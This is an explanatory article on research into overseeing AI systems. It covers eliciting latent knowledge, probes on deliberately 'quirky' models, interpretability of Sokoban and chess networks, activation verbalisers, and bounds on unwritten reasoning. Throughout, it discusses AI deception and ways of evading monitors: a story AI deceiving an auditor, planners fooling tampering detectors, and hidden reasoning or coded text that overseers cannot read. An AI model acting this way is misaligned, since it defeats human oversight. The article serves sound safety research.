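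AI assistants could help operators produce more difficult examples by teaching them more physics. Christiano and colleagues object that training a network to predict something may take far fewer resources than teaching people to understand it. For example, they suggest that a future model that can explain why each protein folds as it does could take far more resources to train than one that only predicts how it folds. With limited resources, the predictor might therefore always have learned some things that people and their assistants haven't.

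Another proposal is to leave the labels alone and penalise complicated reporters. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people think, while the direct translator needs only something like a dictionary, so the penalty should favour the translator when both fit the data equally well. But the dictionary may grow as AI systems improve, while the model of human thinking stays the same size. If the predictor works in terms of physical fields, the direct translator has to get from fields to atoms, from atoms to objects, and from objects to an answer about how many people are in the room. It may eventually become more complicated than the human simulator.

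The builder can also use the order of the predictor's calculations. The predictor has to calculate what happens in the room before it can calculate what the camera will show. The direct translator can answer as soon as the theft appears in the calculation, but the human simulator needs the predicted footage, which comes later. Penalising the use of late results therefore seems to favour honest answers.

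The breaker responds with a careful robber, who rigs the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the camera is rigged, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, even before it is settled whether the robber will take it. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so can therefore answer earlier than the direct translator. If this shortcut ever saves time during training, the penalty will favor it.

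None of these counterexamples shows that a real network would learn the bad reporter. The simplest training method might work, as the researchers accept. In 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year. In 2026 Friedl and colleagues stated the problem more precisely but offered no solution.

### Experiments with known answers

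To test a reporter, researchers need to know the truth but keep it out of training. Roger and colleagues built four text datasets to do this. Each example comes with several readings that are supposed to show whether something good happened. In a "trusted" set of easy examples, the readings are always right. In an "untrusted" set, the readings are sometimes all positive even though the good thing didn't happen, and the information about which cases these are is withheld from training.

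The first dataset turns the SmartVault into short Python programs. The vault is a list that initially contains a diamond object, and a protector and a robber each run code. The sensor readings are the highest shine in the list, the highest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. In one false success, a rock as hard as a diamond remains in the list while other code fakes the shine reading and the printed description. Each version of the dataset has 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training programs, and 10 per cent of the untrusted ones are false successes.

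The researchers first trained language models with between 350 million and 7 billion weights to predict the readings, like the predictor in the thought experiment. They then tried to turn each model into a detector of false successes and scored the detectors by AUROC, which here is the probability that a detector ranks a random real success above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They used detectors trained on the true answers as a ceiling.

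| Task | Readings | Source of false successes | Best techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond still in the vault? | Shine, hardness, printed description | Decoys and altered code | Four much better than simple baselines |
| Will an AI system in a story reach its profit target? | Website, phone call to the bank, transaction records | The system plans to deceive the auditor | Three better than baselines, but far from perfect |
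| Does a text meet a condition that triggers certain edits? | Three features of the edited text | Other edits produce similar features | Better than baselines, but well below the ceiling |
| Is a program correct? | Results of 5 to 10 tests | The tests miss the error | None clearly better than baselines |

The paper is inconsistent about the diamond result. Its summary and discussion describe the four techniques as close to the ceiling, but its results section states that none came close.

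One of the better techniques uses traces of failed tampering. A robber who fakes the hardness but forgets the shine leaves contradictory readings, as do about 3,000 of the untrusted programs in each version. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, to recognise internal signs of these contradictions, then used it on cases where every reading looked fine. This is a good reason to have several sensors, since even a sensor that a system can fool may catch its earlier attempts. The technique is less useful against a planner that rarely fails. The last two datasets contained no strong traces of failed tampering, which may be one reason the results were worse.

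In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's activations still contain the truth when its answers are false. For each of 12 sets of true-or-false questions, they trained a separate copy of each of eight language models, the largest with 12 billion weights, which made 96 models. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. On addition questions with Bob in the prompt, for instance, a model learned to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high, as in 31 + 16 = 57.

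The researchers trained probes on prompts with Alice's name and used them on prompts with Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could learn to detect either. This is the ambiguity between the two reporters in miniature. The probes mostly learned to detect the correct answer, especially when they read the middle layers of the network. Mallen and colleagues measured success as the share of the performance gap that a probe recovered,

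$\text{PGR} = \dfrac{A_{\text{probe}} - A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{floor}}}$

where each $A$ is an AUROC. The floor comes from a probe trained to reproduce Bob's mistakes, and the ceiling from one trained on true answers in Alice's prompts.

The best type of probe recovered 89 per cent of the gap. In a harder test, the researchers trained the probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and used them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best type then recovered 75 per cent, an AUROC of about 0.79 given an average floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. The share recovered ranged from 40 per cent on a set of science questions to 92 per cent on another dataset.

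Two methods that learn without labels did much worse when the researchers trained them on all the examples, as their inventors intended. They recovered 15 and 36 per cent in the same hard test, even though the researchers used true labels to decide which end of each scale meant "true". This is discouraging, because a method that needs no labels would avoid labellers' mistakes.

Mallen and colleagues also built an alarm that learns what the probes' outputs normally look like on Alice's easy questions and measures how far a new case departs from that pattern, without trying to find the right answer. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. An alarm like this might be enough for the SmartVault, since the owner could reject any plan that set it off. But the alarm may be responding partly to the name Bob, which appears in every prompt that gets a false answer, and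 a plan that tampers with a camera wouldn't carry a label like that.

### Work since 2025

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to play a version of the party game Taboo, in which it gives hints about a secret word but never states it. The word appears in neither the training data nor the prompt. The researchers recovered it both from the model's outputs alone and by examining its activations. The experiment comes closer to a model that keeps a secret than Bob's wrong sums do. But because the output-only methods also worked, it isn't strong evidence that overseers need to look inside the model, and the researchers call it a proof of concept.

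Some newer proposals train the model itself to do the reporting. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes training an additional persona inside a language model to reveal what the model knows. The persona has direct access to the model's internal states, unlike a separate network that translates activations into text. This may help it find the relevant information, but developers still have to teach it what an honest report is, using examples they can check. A persona that learned to report whatever its trainers would believe could pass the same checks.

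*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model on labels produced under a range of oversight standards, from poor to good, instead of just one. Developers tell the model which standard applies to each label, and when they use the model, they ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would want. They hope the model will learn how answers change as oversight improves and extend that trend beyond any evaluator used in training. The trend might lead to the truth, or only to the answers that an extremely thorough human team would approve, and that team would still miss the trick with the transistors.

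### From small models to superhuman systems

The most encouraging result for superhuman systems is that training the quirky models to give false answers did not erase or scramble the truth in their activations. Probes trained on easy questions also worked on harder ones, as a reporter for a superhuman system would need to.

However, the researchers already knew the information was there, because the same training had taught the models to give correct answers when Alice's name appeared. Christiano and colleagues worry most about a predictor whose concepts don't match human ones, so that "the diamond is in the room" doesn't correspond to any simple pattern in its activations. A probe that reads a simple pattern might then find nothing, or it might find the pattern for "a person would think the diamond is in the room". We can't estimate how likely this is from these experiments, because their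 questions were about things people understand, such as sums.

Another difference, which Roger and colleagues point out, is that they wrote the tampering into their datasets by hand, and nothing in the experiment was trying to get past the detector. If developers train a planner and reject every plan that sets off a detector, they also reward plans the detector misses. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 on a fixed set of examples could do much worse against a planner that has searched through a million alternatives.

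Failures on small models are also hard to interpret. No technique worked well on the program-correctness task, but the model there was poor even at predicting the test results, with an AUROC of about 0.8. It may not have learned to distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones, so there may have been little to elicit. A more capable model would have more knowledge, which could be easier to find, but it would also be able to make more complicated plans.

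For developers who have to act before anyone settles these questions, Christiano and colleagues suggest training many reporters in different ways and rejecting a plan if any of them reports tampering. They reason that a reporter that fails in an unfamiliar situation will probably answer as a person would, that everything looks fine. One alarming answer therefore deserves more weight than many reassuring ones. This rule also rejects some safe plans. If each of 20 reporters wrongly flags 1 per cent of safe plans, and their mistakes are independent, the group will reject about 18 per cent of safe plans. The argument fails if training rewards any of the reporters for being alarming or merely for being different. The researchers expected that these methods would almost certainly break down for models large enough to have learned to pursue goals of their own.

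## Reading a trained network from the inside

An overseer would depend less on sensors if researchers could find the plan inside a network and read it before the network acted. Mallen and colleagues used their probes to answer one narrow question at a time, such as whether a sum is correct. Researchers also use white-box methods more ambitiously, to work out how a network gets from its input to its action. They have made the most progress with small networks that play games, where people already know roughly what a plan looks like.

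### Prediction and intervention

A linear probe calculates a score for each possible answer to a question, such as "Which way will the network push this box?":

$\ell_k = w_k \cdot g$

where $g$ is the list of activations at one place in the network, $w_k$ is the probe's list of weights for answer $k$, and $\ell_k$ is the score. The probe gives the answer with the highest score. Researchers fit the weights on examples where they know the answer, then test the probe on new ones.

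If the probe does well, the information is present in a simple form, but the network may not use it. A network that steers a car might have activations that reveal the colour of the car in front, even though colour has no effect on the steering. The probe may also have learned to compute the answer itself. To check for this, researchers train the same kind of probe on the raw input, or on a network with random weights, and compare the results.

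In a causal intervention, researchers change the activations and see what happens to the output. They can set an activation to zero (ablation) or copy in its value from a run on a different input (activation patching). They can also push the activations towards a chosen answer by adding the probe's own weights,

$g' = g + w_k$

If the network uses this information, its behaviour should change in the way the researchers predicted. Changing an activation that is only correlated with the behaviour would not have this effect, so intervention is stronger evidence than prediction. But a large enough change to almost any part of a network will disrupt its behaviour, so a convincing experiment also needs a comparison with random changes of similar size.

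### Plans in a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game from rewards, with no built-in model of what its moves do. The network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the grid, and it updates them three times before each move.

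The researchers guessed that the network would represent two facts about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either could also be "never". Probes that read only the 32 numbers for a square predicted these facts far better than probes that read the raw board. When drawn as arrows on the grid, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before its first move, the probes predicted its later actions more accurately, as they should if the network was improving a plan while it waited.

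Bush and colleagues then tried to change the network's plan. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and another 200 in which one box could be pushed along a short or a long route. The network normally takes the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one, and counted a success when the network solved the level using the long route.

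| Layer changed | Player takes long route | Same, with random vectors | Box takes long route | Same, with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, so the success rates mean little without them. The difference is still large, especially in the last layer.

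In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network of the same design without using probes. They looked through all 96 of its channels, each a grid with one number per square. Most had a plain meaning. For example, one kind of channel has high values on the squares from which a box will later move right. They identified 59 channels that hold the plan, and worked out from the weights between channels how the network builds it.

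1. Some weights respond to boxes, targets and the player, and mark the first squares of possible routes.
2. Others extend these routes a few squares at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it.
4. If two routes compete for the same box, the one with the higher values suppresses the other.

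To test this account, Taufeeque and colleagues wiped what the 59 plan channels had carried over from earlier steps, and the share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while wiping 37 randomly chosen plan channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent. They also used the account to extend the network's range. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but when they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, it could solve a 40-by-40 level.

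The researchers also found that earlier probes had given weight to channels that correlated with the plan but did not cause it. Using those probes to change the player's next move worked 20.7 per cent of the time, compared with 53.2 per cent when they used the channels directly. For box movements, the rates were much closer, at 82.5 and 86.3 per cent.

During training, the network lost 0.1 points for every step, but the values in its plan channels do not reflect the length of a route. It picks short routes only because they connect to the target sooner. An overseer would not learn this from the network's scores. The mismatch is harmless in Sokoban, but in a more important task an overseer would want to know that a system's internal measure of success differed from the one used in training.

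The researchers could not label 21 of the 96 channels. The remaining loss of 10.5 per cent also means that the plan channels don't fully explain the network. Even so, as far as Taufeeque and colleagues know, nobody has described a network of this complexity in more detail. Sokoban made the work easier, because each square of the board has its own place in the network.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

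The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search through future positions. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the network looks ahead on its own when the search is removed. The network has 109 million weights and, without search, is still rated above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

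From 900,000 puzzles, the researchers kept 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version did not. For each, they made a small change to the board that altered the stronger network's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker one's. They then used activation patching, copying the activations for a single square from the run on the altered board into the run on the original.

Here, the first move is the winning move, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the player's next move. In a middle layer, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower its probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Excluding the landing squares of the first and third moves and the square the researchers had altered, the most influential square reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would lower the probability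 from 50 to 37 per cent.

Attention heads pass information between squares, and Jenner and colleagues also found one that often passes it from the third move's square back to the first move's. It does this through a single number, one of about 1.5 million of its kind in the network. Setting that number to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of the puzzles. A probe on the trained network predicted where the third move would land with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained copy.

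This is good evidence that the network looks ahead, but it leaves much more unexplained than the Sokoban work. The researchers used only 2.5 per cent of the original puzzle set, choosing puzzles where look-ahead was likely to be necessary and to have succeeded. They do not describe the algorithm and did not test whether the network compares several lines of play. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) later found evidence that it does, and that it processes positions up to seven moves ahead. Cruz also found that the network's look-ahead varies greatly from one position to another.

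*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on puzzles that the network solves partway through its computation but gets wrong in its output. It concludes that look-ahead still works normally in these cases, but that learned priors, roughly the habits the network acquired in training, override it. An overseer who had found the look-ahead mechanism and assumed that it determines the output would have predicted the wrong move.

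### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The researchers who studied Sokoban and Leela looked for things that already had a name. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) instead searched AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, for chess knowledge that people might not have.

They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. AlphaZero's search chooses one line of play and rejects others. The researchers looked for a vector $v$, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

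$v \cdot z_t^{+} \geq v \cdot z_t^{-}$

at every step $t$, where $z_t^{+}$ are the network's activations along the chosen line and $z_t^{-}$ those along a rejected one. Such a vector might measure a quality that the chosen line has more of. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

This method produces many candidates, some of which are familiar ideas or apply to only one position. The researchers first tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each one from examples and apply it to new positions, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then kept a candidate only if they could reconstruct its vector better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates.

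Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, then solved puzzles based on some of these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles before solving new ones based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

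All four improved, but the numbers are small. The percentages fit 12 puzzles per round for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, which would make the gains five, three, two and one puzzles. The study had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's lines, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. On one concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle afterwards.

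The players' comments suggest that they learned something. One called an idea "not natural" but could explain why it worked. However, they learned from examples, and nobody translated the vectors into rules. The experiment also doesn't measure what share of AlphaZero's moves these concepts account for.

### Turning a language model's activations into words

A language model might represent a much wider range of things than a network that plays a board game, and its ideas have no fixed places like the squares on a board. Two methods from 2026 therefore produce words, which people can read without deciding beforehand what to look for.

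Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The verbaliser receives an activation vector and describes it in text. The reconstructor receives only the text and tries to recreate the vector:

$h \rightarrow \text{text} \rightarrow \hat{h}$

Training rewards the pair for making $\hat{h}$ close to $h$. Nobody has to supply correct descriptions, so the verbaliser cannot learn to copy labellers' mistakes the way the SmartVault's reporter could.

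Reconstruction tests the text's accuracy, because the reconstructor is likely to get the vector wrong if the text leaves out something that makes up much of the vector. But a successful reconstruction shows only that the text contains what the reconstructor needs, and a person might take the same words to mean something else. There is also no known correct description to check the text against. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of a description that mentions dogs when the model is reading a baking recipe. This is unlikely to be a true account of the computation, but the post does not call it false because nobody can rule it out.

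A more practical test is whether the descriptions help someone find a fault. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them in audits and checked the findings by independent methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. The agents outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

Reconstruction may still miss small but important parts of a vector. Suppose one component has a tenth of the vector's length and is at right angles to the rest. A description that omits it loses only 1 per cent of the squared length, so training does little to make the verbaliser mention it.

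Other work suggests that small components can matter a lot. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the concepts a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures the effect of activations on the model's later outputs, averaged over many contexts, as Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, explains. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In outline, the lens uses

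$\bar{J} = \mathbb{E}\left[\dfrac{\partial y}{\partial h}\right]$

where $h$ is the activations, $y$ is the later output and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over contexts. Averaging picks out what an activation generally leads the model to say, instead of its effect in one particular sentence.

The researchers, who did this work at the AI company Anthropic, call the representations they found this way the J-space. Anthropic reports that J-space patterns affect the model's performance on reasoning tasks even though they are smaller in magnitude than other representations. For example, once the pattern for "France" is active, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented the model from using its J-space, it still held normal conversations but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions.

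The name comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its activity widely available for report and deliberate thought. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write that Anthropic changed its report before publication, partly in response to their questions. It would be very useful to an overseer if a model's silent reasoning had to pass through a small set of representations that people can read, whether or not anything in the model is conscious.

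The J-space makes only part of the model readable. Anthropic says it plays no part in most of what the model does, including fluent speech, grammar and the recall of simple facts. If a harmful habit were equally automatic, the lens might not detect it.

### DiffusionGemma and the dispute about scale

DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, works on a whole block of text at once and revises it over many steps, rather than writing strictly from left to right. According to *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning*, the model passes on a vector between steps that encodes a probability distribution, so it could in principle do part of its reasoning where nobody can read it.

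In *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* (June 2026), Engels, McDougall and colleagues sent the information that DiffusionGemma's vectors carry between steps through a bottleneck of readable tokens, the words and word fragments that language models use. The model did just as well on its tasks, so it didn't need whatever else the vectors contained for those tasks. The researchers also found that its outputs were about as useful to a monitor as those of Gemma 4, a related model that writes one token after another.

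The model's algorithm was harder to follow because every token in the block can change at every step. In case studies, the researchers found early signs of reasoning out of chronological order. They also found "smearing", in which the model spreads a word over several positions, apparently before it has determined where the word goes.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, interprets these findings as a claim that researchers can often tell what the internal states encode. It considers the work worthwhile but doubts that white-box methods can fully replace written reasoning. It also predicts that these methods will become less effective as models grow.

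The two groups are partly answering different questions. Engels and colleagues measured what one trained model does. Redwood wants a standard that companies can apply before training, so it asks what an architecture would allow, and it puts DiffusionGemma among those that allow much longer chains of unreadable computation. Both could be right, because a model may make little use of its hidden channel now and come to rely on it after more training that rewards only results. Someone would then have to repeat the bottleneck test for each new version, and the developer would have to be willing to act on a bad result.

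Redwood also explains why text that looks readable may not be. In its example, a developer builds a model that repeatedly turns its activations into text with a natural language autoencoder, turns the text back into activations, and continues. If the developer trains the model only on results, the text may become an arbitrary code for the activations. This concern is weaker when auditors use the autoencoder only to inspect a model, because the model doesn't depend on the text. But the autoencoder's training still rewards text that carries information, whether or not people would interpret it correctly.

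The prediction about scale is plausible, but these studies aren't enough to confirm or reject it. Researchers have a detailed account of the small Sokoban network, a partial one of a chess network with 109 million weights, and only fragments of one for large language models. Taufeeque and colleagues add that the algorithms researchers have explained in language models are simpler than Sokoban planning, and that some explanations hold for only a single prompt. But the networks also differ in task, design and how much effort researchers have put into studying them, so size may not be the main reason some are better understood. Larger models could even make interpretation easier, because the verbaliser is itself a language model and might write better descriptions as models improve. A fair test would apply one method to models of increasing size that all perform the same task.

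### Concepts with no human equivalent

Most of these methods look for human concepts from the start. A probe needs labels, so it can only find what somebody thought to label. The Jacobian lens finds the words a model is disposed to output. A natural language autoencoder is less restricted, because it can use a long phrase to describe an idea that has no name, but the phrase must still be in ordinary language.

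Schut and colleagues' method, which finds concepts without starting from human ones, offers the best evidence that people can learn some of a superhuman system's concepts. But the filters kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples, and the people taught were among the best chess players in the world. Many of the rejected candidates were probably familiar ideas or patterns from a single position, but nobody knows how many were real concepts that are too hard to teach. The grandmasters could also follow AlphaZero's line move by move and see why it worked, which would be much harder with a plan for an economy.

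Overseers who don't understand a concept can still intervene on the vector that represents it to see which actions change, or set an alarm for when it is unusually active. They can learn this way that the concept matters and when to look more closely, but they still can't judge whether a plan based on it is good.

### Knowing that an explanation is complete

One correct reading of a network may be enough to expose a harmful plan, but to conclude that there is none, an overseer needs to know that the explanation of the network hasn't left out anything important.

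Researchers can test whether an explanation of a network is complete by removing everything the explanation doesn't mention and checking whether the network still works. The Sokoban explanation only partly passes this test, because of the 10.5 per cent loss. DiffusionGemma did better because its performance didn't fall when researchers restricted it to readable tokens between steps. But that test covers only the information passed between steps, and the computation within each step is still as hard to read as in any other large network.

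Both tests also average over ordinary inputs, so they could miss a mechanism that the network uses only in rare cases, just as KataGo's winning record hid its weakness to ring attacks.

The auditing test for natural language autoencoders has a similar limit. The agents investigated a model in which researchers had planted a fault, so there was something to find and a way to check the answer. An overseer can't infer from their success rate how often the same tools would miss a fault that nobody had planted.

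## How much reasoning can go unwritten

Even if researchers can't read everything inside a network, they may be able to put a limit on how much unwritten reasoning it can do. The chess network that Cruz studied processed positions up to seven moves ahead without writing anything down. An overseer of a language model would like to know whether the model could work out a much longer plan between one written word and the next.

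*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) introduces a formal measure called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of computation a model can do without passing through a step people can read. A standard language model can do a vast number of calculations in parallel, but only a limited number in sequence before it has to write a word. If a task needs a longer sequence, some of the reasoning has to appear in the text.

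### Circuits and depth

Brown-Cohen and his co-authors define the length of a chain using circuits, a concept from computer science. Numbers enter a circuit on input wires and pass through gates. Each gate does one simple operation, such as adding two numbers or applying a function to a single number. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output.

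Depth counts only operations that must happen one after another. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but a circuit can add them in 512 pairs, then add the results in 256 pairs, and so on. This takes ten rounds, so the circuit's depth is $\log_2 1024 = 10$.

Many circuits can compute the same function, and some are deeper than they need to be. The depth of a network is therefore the depth of the shallowest one,

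$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C} \max_{P \in C} \text{Length}(P)$

where $f_\theta$ is the function that a network with weights $\theta$ computes, $C$ is a circuit that computes it, and $P$ is a path through $C$. The number of gates in $C$ may grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of weights. Without this limit, an enormous table listing the right output for every possible input could make a deep network look shallow.

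Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the circuit formed by the network's own operations, whose depth is an upper bound on that of the shallowest one. A low bound is reassuring because it rules out longer chains of reasoning, but a high bound is weak evidence of hidden reasoning, since a shallower circuit may exist and the network may not use its depth for anything like reasoning.

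Counting layers would be easier, but people would first have to agree on what a layer is. Circuit depth also has the advantage of an existing body of theory. If widely believed conjectures hold, an ordinary computer can solve some problems in reasonable time that low-depth circuits cannot, including a standard form of planning under uncertainty. This suggests that a shallow network would struggle to do much planning in a single run. But the theory describes how difficulty grows as problems get larger, so an overseer can't use it to determine which plans a particular network could make in a single run.

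### Counting a small network by hand

For a language model, the circuit for a whole answer contains a copy of the network for every token the model writes, and each token feeds into the copies after it. Someone then marks certain points, or nodes, in the circuit as interpretable. These normally include the tokens that go in and come out. Opaque serial depth is

$\max_{u} \text{Depth}(f_\theta^{u})$

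where $u$ is an interpretable node and $f_\theta^{u}$ is the function that computes it from the interpretable nodes before it. The algorithm for an upper bound has four steps.

1. Start at an interpretable node and work backwards through the operations that produced it.
2. Give each operation a depth. An operation on one or two numbers counts as 1, and a sum over $n$ numbers counts as $\log_2 n$, rounded up.
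3. Add up the depths along each path, and stop a path when it reaches another interpretable node.
4. Do this for every interpretable node and take the longest path found.

The paper's example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. The hidden units then apply a nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

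| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | Nonlinear function | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 (only one input) | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 (four numbers) | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 (four numbers) | none | 3 |
| Whole network | | | | 9 |

Suppose people could read all four numbers leaving the second hidden layer. By the same rules, the longest unreadable path would fall from 9 to 6. If they could read only three of the four, the longest path would still be 9, because it could go through the fourth. A readable step therefore reduces the depth only if no path can bypass it.

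### Bounds for Gemma

Brown-Cohen and colleagues then apply the method to Gemma 3, a family of openly available language models from Google DeepMind. They count only the input and output tokens as interpretable. In the formulas, $T$ is the number of tokens in the text.

| Model | Layers | Depth | Depth at the longest text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | $4370 + 8\log_2 T$ | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | $6036 + 10\log_2 T$ | 6,206 |
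| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | $8482 + 16\log_2 T$ | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | $11322 + 20\log_2 T$ | 11,662 |

In the smallest model, 22 of the 26 layers attend to at most 512 tokens, and each has a depth of 169. The other four attend to the whole text, and each has a depth of $151 + 2\log_2 T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the text. Converting tokens into vectors at the start and back into tokens at the end adds 48. With 32,768 tokens, $\log_2 T$ is 15, so the total depth is 4,490. Doubling the length of the text would add only 8.

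Working this out by hand can take several hours, so the researchers released a program that does it in seconds. It misses some shortcuts and overestimates the depth of these models by about 28 per cent. They also used it on a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Its depth was 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of weights at a time. They conclude that the mixture-of-experts design probably reduces depth. However, the model they tested had 28 layers, compared with Gemma's 48, and handled texts of only 512 tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

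*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) applies the same program to the newer Gemma 4 models. The largest conventional one, with 31 billion weights, has a bound of 13,750, slightly below the program's 14,856 for Gemma 3 27B. A mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion weights has a bound of 21,235, but that figure includes a sorting step that the model later reverses and that adds nothing to its reasoning. Between these two generations, the largest conventional model became more capable without any clear increase in depth.

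### How depth grows in different architectures

Upper bounds also show what would happen if developers changed the architecture. Let $L$ be the number of layers, $D$ the length of the activation vectors and $T$ the number of tokens. The notation $O(\cdot)$ describes how fast a quantity grows, ignoring constant factors.

Most language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention step, which gathers information from earlier tokens and includes a sum over up to $T$ numbers. Its other large sums run over vectors whose length is proportional to $D$. A layer therefore has depth $O(\log T + \log D)$, and the whole network has depth

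$O(L(\log T + \log D))$

The length of the text makes little difference to how much reasoning can go unwritten, because information inside the network can only move up through the layers. The result of a late layer can reach an early layer for the next token only through the token the model writes.

A recurrent network carries a vector from each token to the next as a memory. An unreadable path can now go up a layer or along to the next token, and each move has depth $O(\log D)$. The path can go up at most $L$ times and along at most $T$ times, since nothing takes it back down. The total is

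$O((L + T)\log D)$

which grows in direct proportion to the length of the text once the text is long. The Sokoban network carried its plan from move to move in a memory of this kind.

With a latent chain of thought, the model feeds its final vector back into its first layer instead of choosing a word. If people can't read these vectors, a path can climb through all the layers again at every step. For $T_{\text{cot}}$ latent steps, the depth is

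$O(L \cdot T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D))$

Finally, a model might store unreadable vectors in a permanent memory, fetch them for a later task, work on them and store the result. The model could repeat this indefinitely, so $L$, $T$ and $D$ would no longer limit the depth.

| Architecture | How unreadable information moves | Growth of depth |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with written reasoning | Up through the layers | $O(L(\log T + \log D))$ |
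| Recurrent network | Up, or along to the next token | $O((L + T)\log D)$ |
| Latent chain of thought | Up, along, and back to the first layer | $O(L \cdot T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D))$ |
| Permanent opaque memory | From one task to another | No bound |

The differences are very large in practice. If Gemma 3 27B, which has a depth of 11,662 operations, took 1,000 latent steps, it could do up to about 11.7 million operations in sequence without producing anything a person could read. If it instead wrote 1,000 tokens of ordinary reasoning, it could do about as much computation in sequence, but it would never go more than 11,662 operations without producing something readable. This calculation is only an illustration, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't give a numerical example.

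### A shallow network that nobody can read

The growth rates also apply to systems that don't use language. For example, a network that turns camera images into steering commands might have 20 layers of width 1,024 and make ten decisions a second, or 36,000 in an hour. The following figures are rough calculations for this invented network, not published results.

If the network has no memory, each command depends only on the current image. Twenty layers, each with a sum over 1,024 numbers, give a depth of about $20 \times 10 = 200$. Counting the multiplications and nonlinear functions would raise this to 240. If the network carries a memory vector through the whole hour, the formula for recurrent networks gives a depth of $(20 + 36{,}000) \times 10$, or about 360,000, up to a constant factor.

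The memoryless network is therefore far shallower than even the smallest Gemma model, but it has no readable step between the image and the steering command. An overseer could be confident that it isn't developing a plan over an hour, but wouldn't know whether it had responded to the edge of the road or to a shadow.

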